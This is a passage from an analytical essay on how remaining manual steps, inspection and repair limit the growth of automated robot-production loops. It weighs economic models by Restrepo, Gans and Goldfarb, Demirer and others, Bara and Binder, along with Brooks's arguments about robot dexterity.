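With a hundred steps, however, each unit now needs 0.9 corrections on average. If people make them, and each correction takes as long as the step once took by hand, rework alone leaves a manual share of 0.9 percent and creates a labor ceiling of about 111 times the original output. That time assumption fits the motor line, where experienced workers took 141 seconds for three cables, or 47 seconds each. Rework by people speeds up growth now but creates a labor ceiling later, which is usually worthwhile when the goal is for the loop to double quickly.

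A factory doesn't have to test after every step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for a chain of n steps with a check after every k steps, in which a failed check means redoing the whole section since the last one. If each step fails with probability ε and a perfect check costs as much as c steps, the expected cost, measured in steps, is

(n/k) · (k + c) · (1 − ε)^(−k).

The formula describes AI systems, but it also fits a factory that scraps and rebuilds faulty sections. The table uses a hundred steps with 99 percent reliability.

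| Check after every | Total cost if a check costs 1 step | Total cost if a check costs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 202 | 1,111 |
| 10 steps | 122 | 221 |
| 25 steps | 134 | 180 |
| 50 steps | 169 | 198 |
| 100 steps | 276 | 301 |

With cheap automatic tests, the best interval between inspections is about ten steps, and the product costs 22 percent more than one made without mistakes. If inspections are expensive, as they would be if a person did them, the best interval is about 27 steps, so four inspections provide most of the benefit of a hundred.

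Many machine faults persist until someone notices them. Gershwin (2007), in MIT lecture slides on manufacturing, distinguishes these from random failures, which spoil only one part. After a tool breaks, for example, every part is bad until somebody repairs the machine. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 good parts before it goes wrong. If the operator notices after 100 bad parts, 99 percent of the parts are good, and if the operator notices after 10, 99.9 percent are. Detecting the fault sooner in this way improves the yield as much as making the machine break down a tenth as often, and measuring an occasional part may be enough to do it.

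Repeating an imperfect check also helps. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, each further check a product must pass multiplies the odds of accepting an error by the chance that the check passes bad work, divided by the chance that it passes good work. If those chances are 20 percent and 95 percent, two checks reduce accepted errors from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,200.

This holds only if the checks fail independently, and the same is true of backup parts. Two components that each work 99 percent of the time will both fail once in 10,000 uses if their failures are unrelated. The joints in Challenger's boosters had a second O-ring as a backup, but the same cold stiffened both. AI inspectors might also share blind spots. *VeriHarness* (2026) examines mistakes that an AI model made in all ten attempts at a task and that a further AI check, designed to challenge the consensus, also missed.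 A person, or a sensor that works on a different principle, could therefore add more protection than another copy of the same inspector.

Factories can also get good parts without inspecting them. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) compare an "American" system, in which suppliers bid for large orders and the buyer inspects the goods, with a "Japanese" one, in which the buyer places small repeat orders, pays a premium and doesn't inspect. The supplier has an incentive to maintain quality because it would lose the premium if it shipped bad parts, though this works only if the buyer eventually discovers them. Which system costs less depends on the cost of setting up a production run relative to the cost of inspection. Robots that switch quickly between products would make small orders cheaper and so favor the Japanese system, which needs fewer inspectors.

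### Gans and Goldfarb's model of a partly automated job

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (aleximas) explains the model step by step. Output equals the task qualities multiplied together, and the quality of a manual task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. The firm can rent a machine that does a task with a fixed quality θ. If machines take over k of n tasks, the worker divides the freed time among the rest and does each one better.

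Let q₀ be the quality the worker achieved in each task before automation. Output rises if

θ/q₀ > (1 − k/n)^((n−k)/k).

If machines take over five of ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five. Output rises as long as the machines are more than half as good as the worker was. But the last tasks become harder to take over, because a worker with only one task left does it ten times as well as at the start. A machine that replaced the worker would have to match that quality or be cheap enough to make up for the difference.

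This focus effect must be much smaller for most factory work. In the model, quality rises in proportion to time, but a weld that already succeeds 99 percent of the time can improve by only about 1 percent, however long the welder takes. Focus could help much more with diagnosing an unfamiliar fault or planning a new line, where extra thought may prevent an expensive mistake.

The second result is that automation can come in bundles even if machines improve smoothly. If a mechanic diagnoses faults and fits new parts, the plant must keep paying the mechanic until machines can do both. In aleximas's example, a firm has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task if it is the last one left in a job than if 19 others remain. The remaining manual share could therefore stay almost flat for years and then drop suddenly, so its recent trend would be a poor guide to when it will reach zero.

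Labor income can rise under partial automation because good machine work makes the worker's tasks more valuable. Whether employment also rises depends on demand. If lower prices bring few extra sales, the firm needs fewer workers. A loop that reinvests all its output can use every machine it makes, so weak demand would not put its mechanics out of work. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the firm could then replace the worker.

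Gans and Goldfarb don't set out to explain growth. In their model, as aleximas presents it, a firm rents machines at a given cost to help with one job, and none of its output goes into building more machines, so the model gives neither a growth rate nor a date for full automation. Better work on the remaining tasks would raise a loop's yield, but only once. The labor ceiling of 1/s assumes that freed workers use their time to handle more units, whereas the focus effect needs them to spend longer on each unit, and they can't use the same hour for both. As a loop approaches the ceiling, its inspectors would probably have less time per machine, and quality could fall just as people became scarce.

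### Chains with one human check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work in which AI performs several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result. If step i succeeds with probability qᵢ and one check takes time t, the expected human time is

t/(q₁ · q₂ · … · qₘ),

because the AI system repeats the whole chain until the result passes.

Combining steps in this way can make it worthwhile to automate a step that AI does badly. In one example, a person would need 25, 6 and 8 units of time for three steps, and AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. Considered separately, the first two steps take less human time by hand. Doing those two by hand and leaving the third to AI takes 35.4 units of human time. Letting AI do all three and checking only the last takes 15.6, even though AI needs almost four attempts on average to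 get the whole chain right.

The position of the manual steps also matters, because each one in the middle of a process splits a chain of automated steps in two and adds a check. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. People do all four if the two kinds alternate, but AI does the two it is better at if they are next to each other. Data on office workflows fit this pattern, since AI performs consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. A robot factory would benefit from grouping its manual steps at the start or end of the line.

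By this measure, one inspector could replace many manual steps. If each of a hundred robot steps is 99 percent reliable and checking each unit takes ten minutes, each good unit takes 27 minutes of human time. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, it takes 11 minutes.

But the model assumes that failed attempts are free. That is nearly true when drafting a report with an AI subscription, but a factory with a yield of 37 percent builds 2.7 robots for every one that works. It grows at only 0.19 a year, even though it saves its inspectors' time. The model also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is wrong if a worn tool or an incorrect drawing caused the failure. Even software agents often can't correct errors they have found. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten AI agents almost always checked their work but repaired,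 on average, only 49 percent of the faulty solutions those checks exposed.

### Defects that are hard to see

Demirer and colleagues also assume that the final check catches every failure. The table shows what share of accepted units would be defective in a hundred-step product if the check missed some failures.

| Share of bad units the check catches | With 99% reliable steps | With 99.9% reliable steps |
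|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 15% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

An imperfect final check therefore works well when the steps are already reliable, but poorly when the factory uses it to make up for bad work.

Catching the last few defects may also take the most work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes light checks that catch obvious errors and deeper ones that require repeating the work independently or consulting an expert. On the motor line, the inspector hung a 2.5-kilogram weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measured the electrical resistance. Those tests can find a loose cable, but a joint that will crack after a year of vibration could pass both. When Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to pick the best-looking joints, 78 percent of the votes went to the robot's, but appearance is weak evidence of how long a joint will last.

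Some defects are easy to see until another part covers them, then almost impossible to find. Suppose ten of the hundred steps leave defects that nobody can find in the finished product, and the final check catches all the others. If each step is 99 percent reliable, about 10 percent of accepted units still have a hidden defect. A check before each cover goes on can reduce that figure, but better inspection at the end can't. The number of checks a product needs therefore depends largely on how often later work hides earlier work. A camera or an ultrasonic sensor could do many of these checks, and a designer could reduce the number needed by leaving critical joints accessible.

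Companies might also skip the checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when automation becomes cheap and human verification stays expensive, firms use unverified work instead of waiting for it to be checked. A loop that did this would appear to grow faster at first, because every machine built would count as output. The hidden defects would later cause breakdowns that need a mechanic, and faulty parts in any machines the defective ones helped build.

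## Which steps growth actually depends on

Most of the calculations so far assume that a loop needs more of every manual step as it grows. That holds for robot repairs, since twice as many robots break down twice as often. But a country can double its robot factories without doubling its dentists, so a shortage of dentists won't necessarily slow the factories.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

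*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work by whether growth depends on it. For output to grow without limit, *bottleneck work* must either expand without limit or become ever more valuable. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while output grows without limit, and an extra hour of it never becomes extremely valuable.

Restrepo's examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. His examples of likely supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work. He calls these lists illustrative, because the boundary between bottlenecks and supplementary work depends on what people will want and on how production works.

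A bottleneck in this sense becomes more expensive as output grows, but it need not stop growth. Suppose mechanics do a fixed amount X of repair work while output Y grows. In the constant-elasticity model, the value of an extra unit of repair rises in proportion to (Y/X)^(1/σ). That value rises without limit at any finite σ, so repair is a bottleneck. But output has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. If σ is 2, a loop can keep growing at a steady rate with the same mechanics, although their pay keeps rising.

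### Why machines would take over every bottleneck

Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. It assumes that, from some date on, machines can do each task with a finite amount of computing, α(ω) units per unit of task ω. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines, and Restrepo counts the energy those machines use as part of the computing. He also assumes that total computing, Q, grows without limit.

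The proof starts by spreading computing evenly over all tasks. Every task then gets done, and doubling the computing doubles what the machines produce by themselves. Output therefore grows without limit as total computing Q grows, so each bottleneck must either expand without limit or become ever more valuable. If it expands, machines must be doing some of it, because human hours are limited. If it becomes more valuable, an extra unit of it will at some point be worth more than the α(ω) units of computing needed to produce it, because the value of a unit of computing doesn't rise as computing becomes more plentiful. Moving computing to that task then raises output.

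After that, people and computing add to output separately:

Y = A(Q + H) + N.

H is the human work in tasks that machines also do, measured by the computing it saves. N is the limited contribution of people who are most useful doing work that machines leave to them, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Output grows as fast as computing does, however few people there are. Some people may still do bottleneck work alongside machines, so the presence of a mechanic in a robot factory doesn't show that mechanics limit its output. They limit it only if the factory can't send a robot when all the mechanics are busy.

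Robots can be very inefficient at a task without slowing growth much, as long as they can do it. Suppose repair makes up 5 percent of the work, and robots need 100 times as much machine time for it as for other work. Automating everything then takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6, times as much machine time as it would if repair were an ordinary task. In Binder's model, an economy whose robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate still doubles in a year and a half, so this loop should double at least that fast.

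Restrepo's result describes the distant future, however, and gives no date for automating any task. He distinguishes a transition in which computing is scarce, so tasks stay manual until automating them is worth the computing it uses, from one in which know-how is scarce, so they stay manual until someone finds a method. The labor ceiling matters most in the second. A loop could stay near its ceiling for 30 years because no robot can fit gearboxes, and the theorem would still hold.

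The assumption that computing keeps growing is also less safe for a production loop than for Restrepo's economy, where the supply of computing is set outside the model. A loop has to make its own robots and computers, so a manual step that holds up production also holds up their growth.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, take computers far more work than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) uses this observation to challenge Restrepo's result. Restrepo's model already lets automation costs differ between tasks, although Bara presents his change as dropping an assumption that they are all the same. His change is to let some essential physical tasks have an infinite machine cost. Restrepo's proof then fails at the start, because machines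 alone can no longer do every task.

Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between cognitive and physical work. If machines do all the cognitive work and people do all the physical work, output grows at

g_Y = (1 − β)·g_Q + β·(g_L + g_A),

where β is the share of income that goes to physical work, g_Q is the growth of computing, g_L is the growth of the workforce and g_A is the growth of workers' productivity. If β is one half, computing grows by 20 percent a year, and neither the workforce nor its productivity grows, output still grows by 10 percent a year. Human labor slows growth but doesn't stop it. With an elasticity below 1, the constant-elasticity ceiling applies instead.

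In a production loop, g_Q is not a free choice. If machines can grow only as fast as the output they come from, g_Q equals g_Y in the long run, and the formula reduces to

g = g_L + g_A.

Growth then eventually slows to the growth rate of human work, even with an elasticity of 1, but this can take a very long time. If β is 5 percent, the workforce and its productivity are constant, and the number of machines in the loop initially doubles every year, that number grows about 37,000-fold in 20 years, compared with about a million-fold under full automation. The doubling time has then risen to only 1.7 years. The manual step becomes a serious limit much sooner if machine work is a poor substitute for it, as is likely for repair.

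In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Those dates are unreliable. He estimates that the world's AI chips can perform 10²² operations per second, but the example treats that number as their total for a year. With a full year's operations, the same formula gives about 6 years for physical work. The example also has only half a million workers, and using a workforce the size of America's would raise the 6 years to about 35. All three estimates for physical work assume that a shortage of computing is the only obstacle.

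No physical task is likely to have an infinite machine cost forever. Bara suggests that energy use and the need to react in real time could be limits, but a mechanic fits a gearbox in real time on roughly 100 watts, so physics allows it. Infinite cost is still a fair description of a repair that no existing robot can do at any price, or of a signature that the law reserves for a person. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human therapist's touch, but more computing can't make a robot's signature legally valid.

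### A bound for automating one sector

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) writes in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* that completely automating an industry that makes up a share x of the economy can raise GDP at most 1/(1 − x)-fold. He takes this bound from Benjamin Jones's harmonic-mean model. It is the labor ceiling applied to industries instead of tasks, with 1 − x as the share that stays manual.

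Cognitive work makes up perhaps 30 percent of the economy, so automating all of it could raise GDP by a little over 40 percent, or about 3.5 percent a year if the automation takes a decade. Barak adds that the gain could be larger if AI also made other industries more productive, for example through new inventions.

Construction, machinery, primary metals, fabricated metals, motor vehicles and electronics make up about 10 percent of US output in the tables that Binder uses, so under the bound, automating all six completely would raise GDP by no more than about 11 percent. But in the fastest-growing economy that Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the same six sectors make up 62 percent of output, and everything doubles in about a year.

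The two calculations measure different things. If the country suddenly had 100 times as many machine tools and no more of anything else, households would have little use for them, the price would collapse and GDP might hardly rise. But a loop that uses machine tools to build more machine tools doesn't depend on household demand. Barak's bound is reasonable for the value of goods to consumers when industries grow together, but it doesn't limit how much industrial capacity a group of sectors can build.

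### The economy as a graph

anithite, an engineer with experience in manufacturing, makes this objection in an online essay called *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*. In a pipeline, every stage must speed up before more comes out at the end. In a graph of industries that buy from one another, a group that supplies its own needs can grow while the rest stands still. If mines and factories produce ten times as much, nothing requires lawyers to file ten times as many lawsuits. Automated mines and factories could therefore multiply without any change in hospitals or housing, and buy the few things they can't make, such as computer chips.

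The essay's historical example supports its argument less than it first appears to. Factories in the industrial revolution needed workers who were busy growing food, and farm machinery freed those workers. The economy overcame the labor shortage only by raising productivity in farming, the slow sector.

A reader replied that industry is too interconnected to split up. Almost everything is within about three supply-chain steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. A self-sufficient group of industries would have to make nearly all such staples about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. By then it would be as large as the economy of a big country and contain most kinds of industry, so Amdahl's law would apply inside it.

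Binder's tables partly support both sides. The six sectors that make up 62 percent of the fast-growing economy produce a tenth of today's output, so a loop can leave out most of the economy by value. But the rest of the fast-growing economy comes largely from many smaller sectors, and the loop can't leave out the ones that supply the six. A small group of industries can still need hundreds of different products, so one manual step in copper refining could hold up the whole group.

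anithite accepts that the 1/(1 − x) limit holds at first. Most supply chains currently lead back to human labor, so if the number of factories, trains and mines doubled overnight, there wouldn't be enough workers to run them. The limit would stop applying once automation had closed the chains. That agrees with Restrepo's premise, because a chain is closed only when machines can do each step that has to expand. A chain that is 99 percent automated still has a labor ceiling, although a much higher one. The graph argument therefore reduces the list of manual steps that matter, but it doesn't remove the limit from those that remain.

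Growth after the chains close is easier to describe. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a fully autonomous sector inside an ordinary economy that stays roughly constant. The sector reinvests everything it makes, and the ordinary economy adds a fraction s of GDP each year. If the sector starts from nothing, grows at a rate g and needs κ dollars of capital for a dollar of yearly output, it becomes as large as the ordinary economy after

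ln(1 + κg/s)/g years.

If g is 0.79 and κ is assumed to be 1.5, this takes 4.1 years when the ordinary economy contributes 5 percent of GDP and 3.2 years when it contributes 10 percent. More outside investment brings the date forward but doesn't change the sector's eventual growth rate. Outside inputs that the sector can't make for itself can limit that rate, because it needs more of them every year.

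### What a loop can drop, store or buy

The loop can buy an input from the rest of the economy until it needs the entire supply. If a loop that doubles every year starts by using 1 percent of the available supply, it reaches 100 percent after 6.6 years. If it starts at 0.1 percent, that takes about 10 years. Outside suppliers can expand too, but those that rely on manual work eventually run short of workers.

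Storing the input helps only briefly when use is growing fast. A stock that would last n years at today's rate of use lasts only ln(1 + gn)/g years if use grows at a rate g. For a loop that doubles every year, a ten-year stock lasts 3 years and a hundred-year stock lasts about 6. Storage can cover a temporary shortage, but sustained growth requires more production. Work that has to happen on site, such as a repair, can't be stored.

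The table applies these options to five manual steps.

| Manual step | Can the loop drop it? | Can it stockpile it? | Can it buy it in? | Must it expand with the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Yes, except for remaining workers | No | Yes | No, only with the number of workers |
| Cleaning a robot plant | Only the cleaning done for people | No | Yes, from crews who can reach the plant | Yes, for dirt from the machines |
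| Relining a furnace | No | Only the bricks | Yes, at first | Hardly, but lining new furnaces must |
| Assembling cable harnesses | Only if designers remove the cables | Yes, briefly | Yes, for some years | Yes |
| Approving a grid connection | Yes, if the plant makes its own power | Partly, by applying early | No | Only if the number of connections grows |

Medical care is the easiest case. Most of it is supplementary for a loop whose output is factories and machines, because robots don't get ill and a fixed number of mechanics needs roughly the same amount of care however many robots they look after. Medical care might still be a bottleneck for society in Restrepo's sense, if people value an extra hour of it more and more as they grow richer, so whether a step is a bottleneck depends on what counts as output.

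#### Cleaning

Much of the cleaning in a factory serves the people who work there, so a factory without workers needs less of it. Binder estimates what an economy saves when it stops buying things that only human workers need, such as lunches, office space and payroll systems. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, cutting these purchases raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, and offices are the largest saving. Legal and accounting services shrink only partly, because AI-run firms still need audits and financial decisions.

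These savings assume that nobody works in the plant. If three mechanics remain, the building still needs toilets, lights and safe walkways, and the company still needs a payroll. A manual step can therefore cost a plant more than the wages for the hours it takes, and removing the last one can save more than removing those before it.

Metal chips, dust and spilled coolant also build up as machines run, and have to be removed before they jam a bearing or spoil a part. The amount of cleaning grows with the number of machines. Some of it can be delayed, but that leads to more breakdowns, so if people still do the cleaning, it counts toward the labor ceiling.

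#### Relining a furnace

Furnaces that melt metal are lined with heat-resistant brick that slowly wears away. If a lining lasts ten years, an industry that isn't growing has to reline a tenth of its furnaces each year. In a loop that doubles every year, hardly any furnace is ten years old, so only about 0.07 percent of the furnaces in use need relining each year.

But new furnaces need linings too. In the same loop, half of the furnaces at the end of each year are less than a year old, so bricklayers have far more work than before, almost all of it on new furnaces. If robots could line new furnaces but people still had to reline old ones, relining would barely affect the loop while it grew quickly and would become important only after growth slowed. Some linings, however, such as those in the ladles that carry molten steel, wear out in weeks, so their replacement must expand with output from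 the start.

More bricklayers can't make a lining cure faster. Binder lists curing among the physical delays that even the fastest construction has to allow for. Like other fixed delays, though, it doesn't cap growth.

#### Cable harnesses

A cable harness is a bundle of wires, cut to length and fitted with connectors, that carries power and signals through a machine. Robots handle flexible wires badly, and anithite lists harnesses among the jobs that still require people. Harnesses are easy to ship, so a fully automated robot factory can buy them from workshops where people make them by hand. The factory would then appear to have no manual steps, although its supply chain would still depend on manual work.

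In an invented example, each robot needs ten hours of harness work, and the loop makes 10 million robots a year. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that takes 50,000 people, whom the rest of the economy could easily supply. After five more doublings of output it takes 1.6 million people, and after ten it takes 51 million. Buying the harnesses from outside the loop allows several years to find another solution, but the total number of people who can make harnesses still limits how many robots the loop can produce.

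#### Approving a grid connection

A grid operator has to approve a large new plant before it can draw power. The loop can't get this approval elsewhere, since only one operator controls the local grid. Binder's fastest scenarios remove all regulatory time, so they don't measure how much the approval would delay a loop.

The number of approvals depends on how the loop expands. If it builds twice as many plants of the same size each year, it needs twice as many approvals, but if it doubles the size of each plant instead, it needs no extra approvals, although each application may require a longer study of the local grid. Owners can also apply years ahead for more power than they need at first. The power lines must still be built, and at a very large site they may limit growth more than approvals do.

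A plant with its own generators can avoid the grid, unless the law requires a similar approval for the generators. In that case, a few officials could limit the growth of the entire loop, even though an economy can usually grow without more of their work. Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, and official sign-off would normally seem to belong there too. Requiring a signature for each plant makes sign-off a bottleneck, but requiring one only for each design could make it supplementary again.

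## The argument that remaining manual steps will soon be engineered away

A change in the law could remove a grid operator's signature, but most manual steps need an engineering solution. Binder expects engineers to find one for nearly all of them while industry is still expanding, so that a shortage of workers never holds it back for long. This argument depends on four premises:

1. When a manual step becomes scarce, it becomes so valuable that companies put great effort into removing it.
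2. Every manual step has some technical way out.
3. The solutions arrive before the loop runs out of workers.
4. The solutions create less manual work than they remove.

Binder's argument assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, by which he means AI that can do essentially all the work people can do remotely. Such AI could design and operate new machines, so the main remaining obstacles would be workplaces that are awkward for robots and a lack of robot bodies. Without AGI, each of his premises is harder to defend.

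### Whether scarcity attracts enough effort

Removing a manual step that limits a whole industry is worth a great deal. When a loop has reached a labor ceiling of 20 times the original output, cutting manual hours per unit by 1 percent adds output equal to about a fifth of what the economy produced before automation.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts leave out most of this incentive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model has a single stock of ideas, Q, for every task. A machine's productivity at task i is Q^θ · f(i), where θ is the same for all tasks and f(i) never changes. New ideas therefore improve machines by the same percentage at every task, and a shortage of mechanics can't draw research toward repair. Coey expects that, in practice, intense incentives will direct innovation at the bottlenecks. Coey also notes that the model treats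 people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, whereas better tools might make mechanics more productive.

Coey is right about the model but doesn't estimate how much faster directed research would be, and admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building them into a model. Companies have always had reasons to save scarce labor, so the historical pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti use already reflects some directed effort. If σ is 0.3, automation must be about 29 times as fast as that historical pace for a loop to keep doubling every year after everyone is busy. That would take 29 times the effort if results rise in proportion to effort, or about 860 times if doubling the pace takes four times the effort. AI researchers might supply that much thinking, but they would also need many broken machines to practice on.

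*Data-Driven Automation* does include a link between bottlenecks and progress. In its model, doing a task generates data about the task, and a machine's productivity at task i is

f_i · D_i^η,

where D_i is the data so far, f_i measures how much the data help, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. Each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. If data from one task don't help with others, machines take over practically every task in the long run as long as σ is no greater than 1/η. Since η is below 1, this covers every case in which tasks are complements.

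Automation could not stop with some tasks left to people, the argument goes, because a machine would eventually be the cheaper choice for one of those tasks. Machines would keep improving at the tasks they already did, and when tasks are complements, this makes machine time ever cheaper relative to human time. Machines would also keep improving at the manual tasks, because people generate data by doing them.

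Automation can stop partway if σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how much machines gain from data, because capital then keeps flowing to the tasks that machines already do well. This doesn't happen if data from every task help with every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks. Tasks in production are probably complements, so a loop would avoid this even without such spillovers.

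However, the last tasks can take extremely long to automate. With a fixed stock of machines, people's share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is the time since the process began. If η is 0.2, the value in the paper's illustrations, the share halves only when t has grown 16-fold. If the share reached 5 percent after 10 years, it would reach 2.5 percent 160 years after the start. In one simulation, automation keeps slowing once machines do about 95 percent of tasks.

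A production loop keeps adding machines, which greatly speeds up automation. In a version of the model where the economy invests and all tasks are alike, automation finishes and output becomes infinite at a finite date. People's share of tasks falls at least as fast as the stock of machines grows, so a loop that doubled its machines every year would at least halve its manual share each year. But this result depends on the model's assumption that machines can do every task from the start, if at a high cost (f_i is above zero for all tasks), because adding robots doesn't help with a repair that no robot can do.

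*Data-Driven Automation* also gives a reason to think markets would put too little effort into bottlenecks. Companies in the model share their data for free, so they ignore its value to others. When tasks are complements, a planner would at first assign more machines than the market does to the tasks with little data. The paper also describes how easily automated work can draw investment away from other tasks and delay their automation, but its own formula implies such a delay only if σ is above 1. With complements, better machines for programming bring the automation of repair forward.

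Progress on repair also depends on slower feedback than progress on software does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI agents doing AI research can quickly test changes and see which ones speed up their progress. But to learn whether a new gearbox needs fewer repairs, an engineer has to run it until it breaks.

### Ways to remove a manual step

A robot that can do everything a mechanic does is the most obvious solution, but changing the work is often easier. The table gives six methods, with examples mostly from Binder.

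| Method | Example | Work that may stay manual |
|---|---|---|
| More capable robot | A humanoid that uses a mechanic's tools | Whatever it can't reach or feel |
| Redesigned product | A bead of sealant from a robot replaces a peel-and-stick gasket | Repairs on older models |
| Prefabrication | A factory builds and tests a whole power room, then ships it as one unit | Connections on site |
| Module replacement | A technician swaps a robot's arm | Repair of the old arm |
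| Fittings made for machines | Dowel pins align a module as it slides into place | Work in plants with older fittings |
| Parts that fail less often | A robot's wrist has no moving cables | The remaining breakdowns |

The wrist of Figure AI's humanoid robot is one example of a design change that removes manual work. The forearm was the part of the Figure 02 that failed most often during more than 1,250 hours of work at a BMW plant, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Collision Repair Mag reports that the next model has no circuit board or moving cables between the wrist motors and the main computer. This removes a source of repairs and some cable assembly, which robots do badly.

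The online essay *Toward deep automation* argues that specialized machines suit mass production much better than humanoids. If a product takes 1,000 motions to make, a line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, can replace 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much per dollar. The speed advantage is smaller in parcel sorting, where The Robot Report puts specialized machines at 1,300 to nearly 3,000 picks an hour, compared with about 1,000 for the best humanoid demonstrations. Even a modest gain in speed still helps if the machine is also cheaper.

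The essay treats assembling one-off equipment as the hardest work to automate but also the least important, because it happens rarely. That is reasonable for a factory that runs the same machines for decades. But in a loop that doubles every year, assembling and installing equipment is one of the most common jobs. It becomes routine only if the loop builds the same plant repeatedly.

### A repair worked through

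The Atlas humanoid, which Boston Dynamics unveiled as a product in January 2026, is designed for easy repair. Its joints use only two types of motor, and the same spare arm fits either side of the body. Boston Dynamics (2026) says any limb can be replaced in the field in under five minutes.

In an invented example, a robot breaks down five times a year and each repair takes a mechanic four hours, for a total of 20 hours a year. After a redesign, a technician takes 15 minutes to find the robot, swap the limb and check that it works. Somebody then spends two hours repairing the limb at a bench. The table adds one improvement at a time.

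| Repair method | Human hours per breakdown | Breakdowns per year | Human hours per robot per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic repairs the robot in place | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| A technician swaps the limb and people repair it at a bench | 2.25 | 5 | 11.25 |
| Machines do nine in ten bench repairs | 0.45 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Limbs fail half as often | 0.45 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Robots do nine in ten swaps | 0.225 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

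Swapping the limb gets the robot back to work in minutes, but it saves less than half of the human time because the broken limb still needs a repair. Doing that repair at a bench makes it much easier to automate, because the limb is clamped in a known position under good light instead of hanging from a robot in a crowded aisle. The loop could instead scrap broken limbs, which would save the bench work but require it to make more limbs.

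Altogether, human repair time falls about 36-fold, or slightly more than five halvings. If repair were the only manual step, annual doubling could continue for another five years. In the earlier example with 10 million workers, however, each new robot also takes 100 hours to install, so the redesign raises the number of robots at which growth first slows from 202 million to only about 250 million and delays the slowdown by about four months. The eventual number of robots nearly triples, from 667 million to 1.9 billion.

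Most of the improvements in the table are still to come. Boston Dynamics offers its customers certification to repair Atlas themselves, so for now the design saves technicians' time but doesn't replace them.

### Touch, hidden parts and flexible materials

Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks could not be automated if an economy with AGI had to automate everything today. He considers work done by feel the hardest to automate, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or turning a screw inside a cabinet. Flexible materials are also difficult. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can lay out a whole cable harness. Binder is less sure about jobs that need a lot of force in an awkward place, though a robot could clamp itself to something solid.

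Robots could do a larger group of tasks, but only awkwardly, mainly on equipment built for human hands. If "a few percent" means 3 percent of working hours, the labor ceiling is 33 times the original output, and a loop that doubles every year reaches it in about five years. Binder did not grade the tasks one by one, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, gives reasons to expect the problem of touch to last. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

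Brooks's main argument is that robots lack training data on touch. AI systems learned to handle speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record them in a way that preserves what people need to understand them. No comparable technology exists for recording, transmitting and replaying touch. Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoids on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not what they feel. Brooks concludes that a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

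This also weakens the case based on *Data-Driven Automation*, which models people as generating useful data whenever they do a task. But a mechanic who finds a loose screw by feel leaves almost no data that a robot can learn from, unless the mechanic wears a glove that records forces. A group at MIT has built a device of this kind, in which a robot hand with touch sensors moves in parallel with the wearer's own.

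Binder answers that robots can do most work without hands as good as ours. People whose fingers are permanently numb learn to guide them by sight, and people with split-hook prostheses, which are little more than two rigid fingers worked by a cable, farm and weld. A robot doesn't need to grip a welding torch, because an engineer can bolt the torch to its arm. It would matter little if robots were slow at a small share of the work. Mistakes are a more serious problem, because while some are harmless, such as dropping a match, others can't be easily undone, and a crooked screw may ruin the part.

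Brooks would probably accept much of this answer. He disputes the claim that humanoids can take over people's jobs without any change to the work. In reply to a reader, he notes that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work, and Binder proposes doing the same for robots. Brooks also says shippers adopted soft packages because suction cups grip them easily. He expects many robots within fifteen years, including some with wheels for feet and simple grippers for hands.

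They do disagree about how common hidden work is. Brooks, who has visited well over 100 factories, thinks a large portion of manufacturing workers constantly reach into spaces they can't see and recognize objects by feel. Binder believes such work is a small fraction of labor. Neither has counted how much of it there is, and a count would help more in estimating the remaining manual share than further demonstrations of robots folding shirts.

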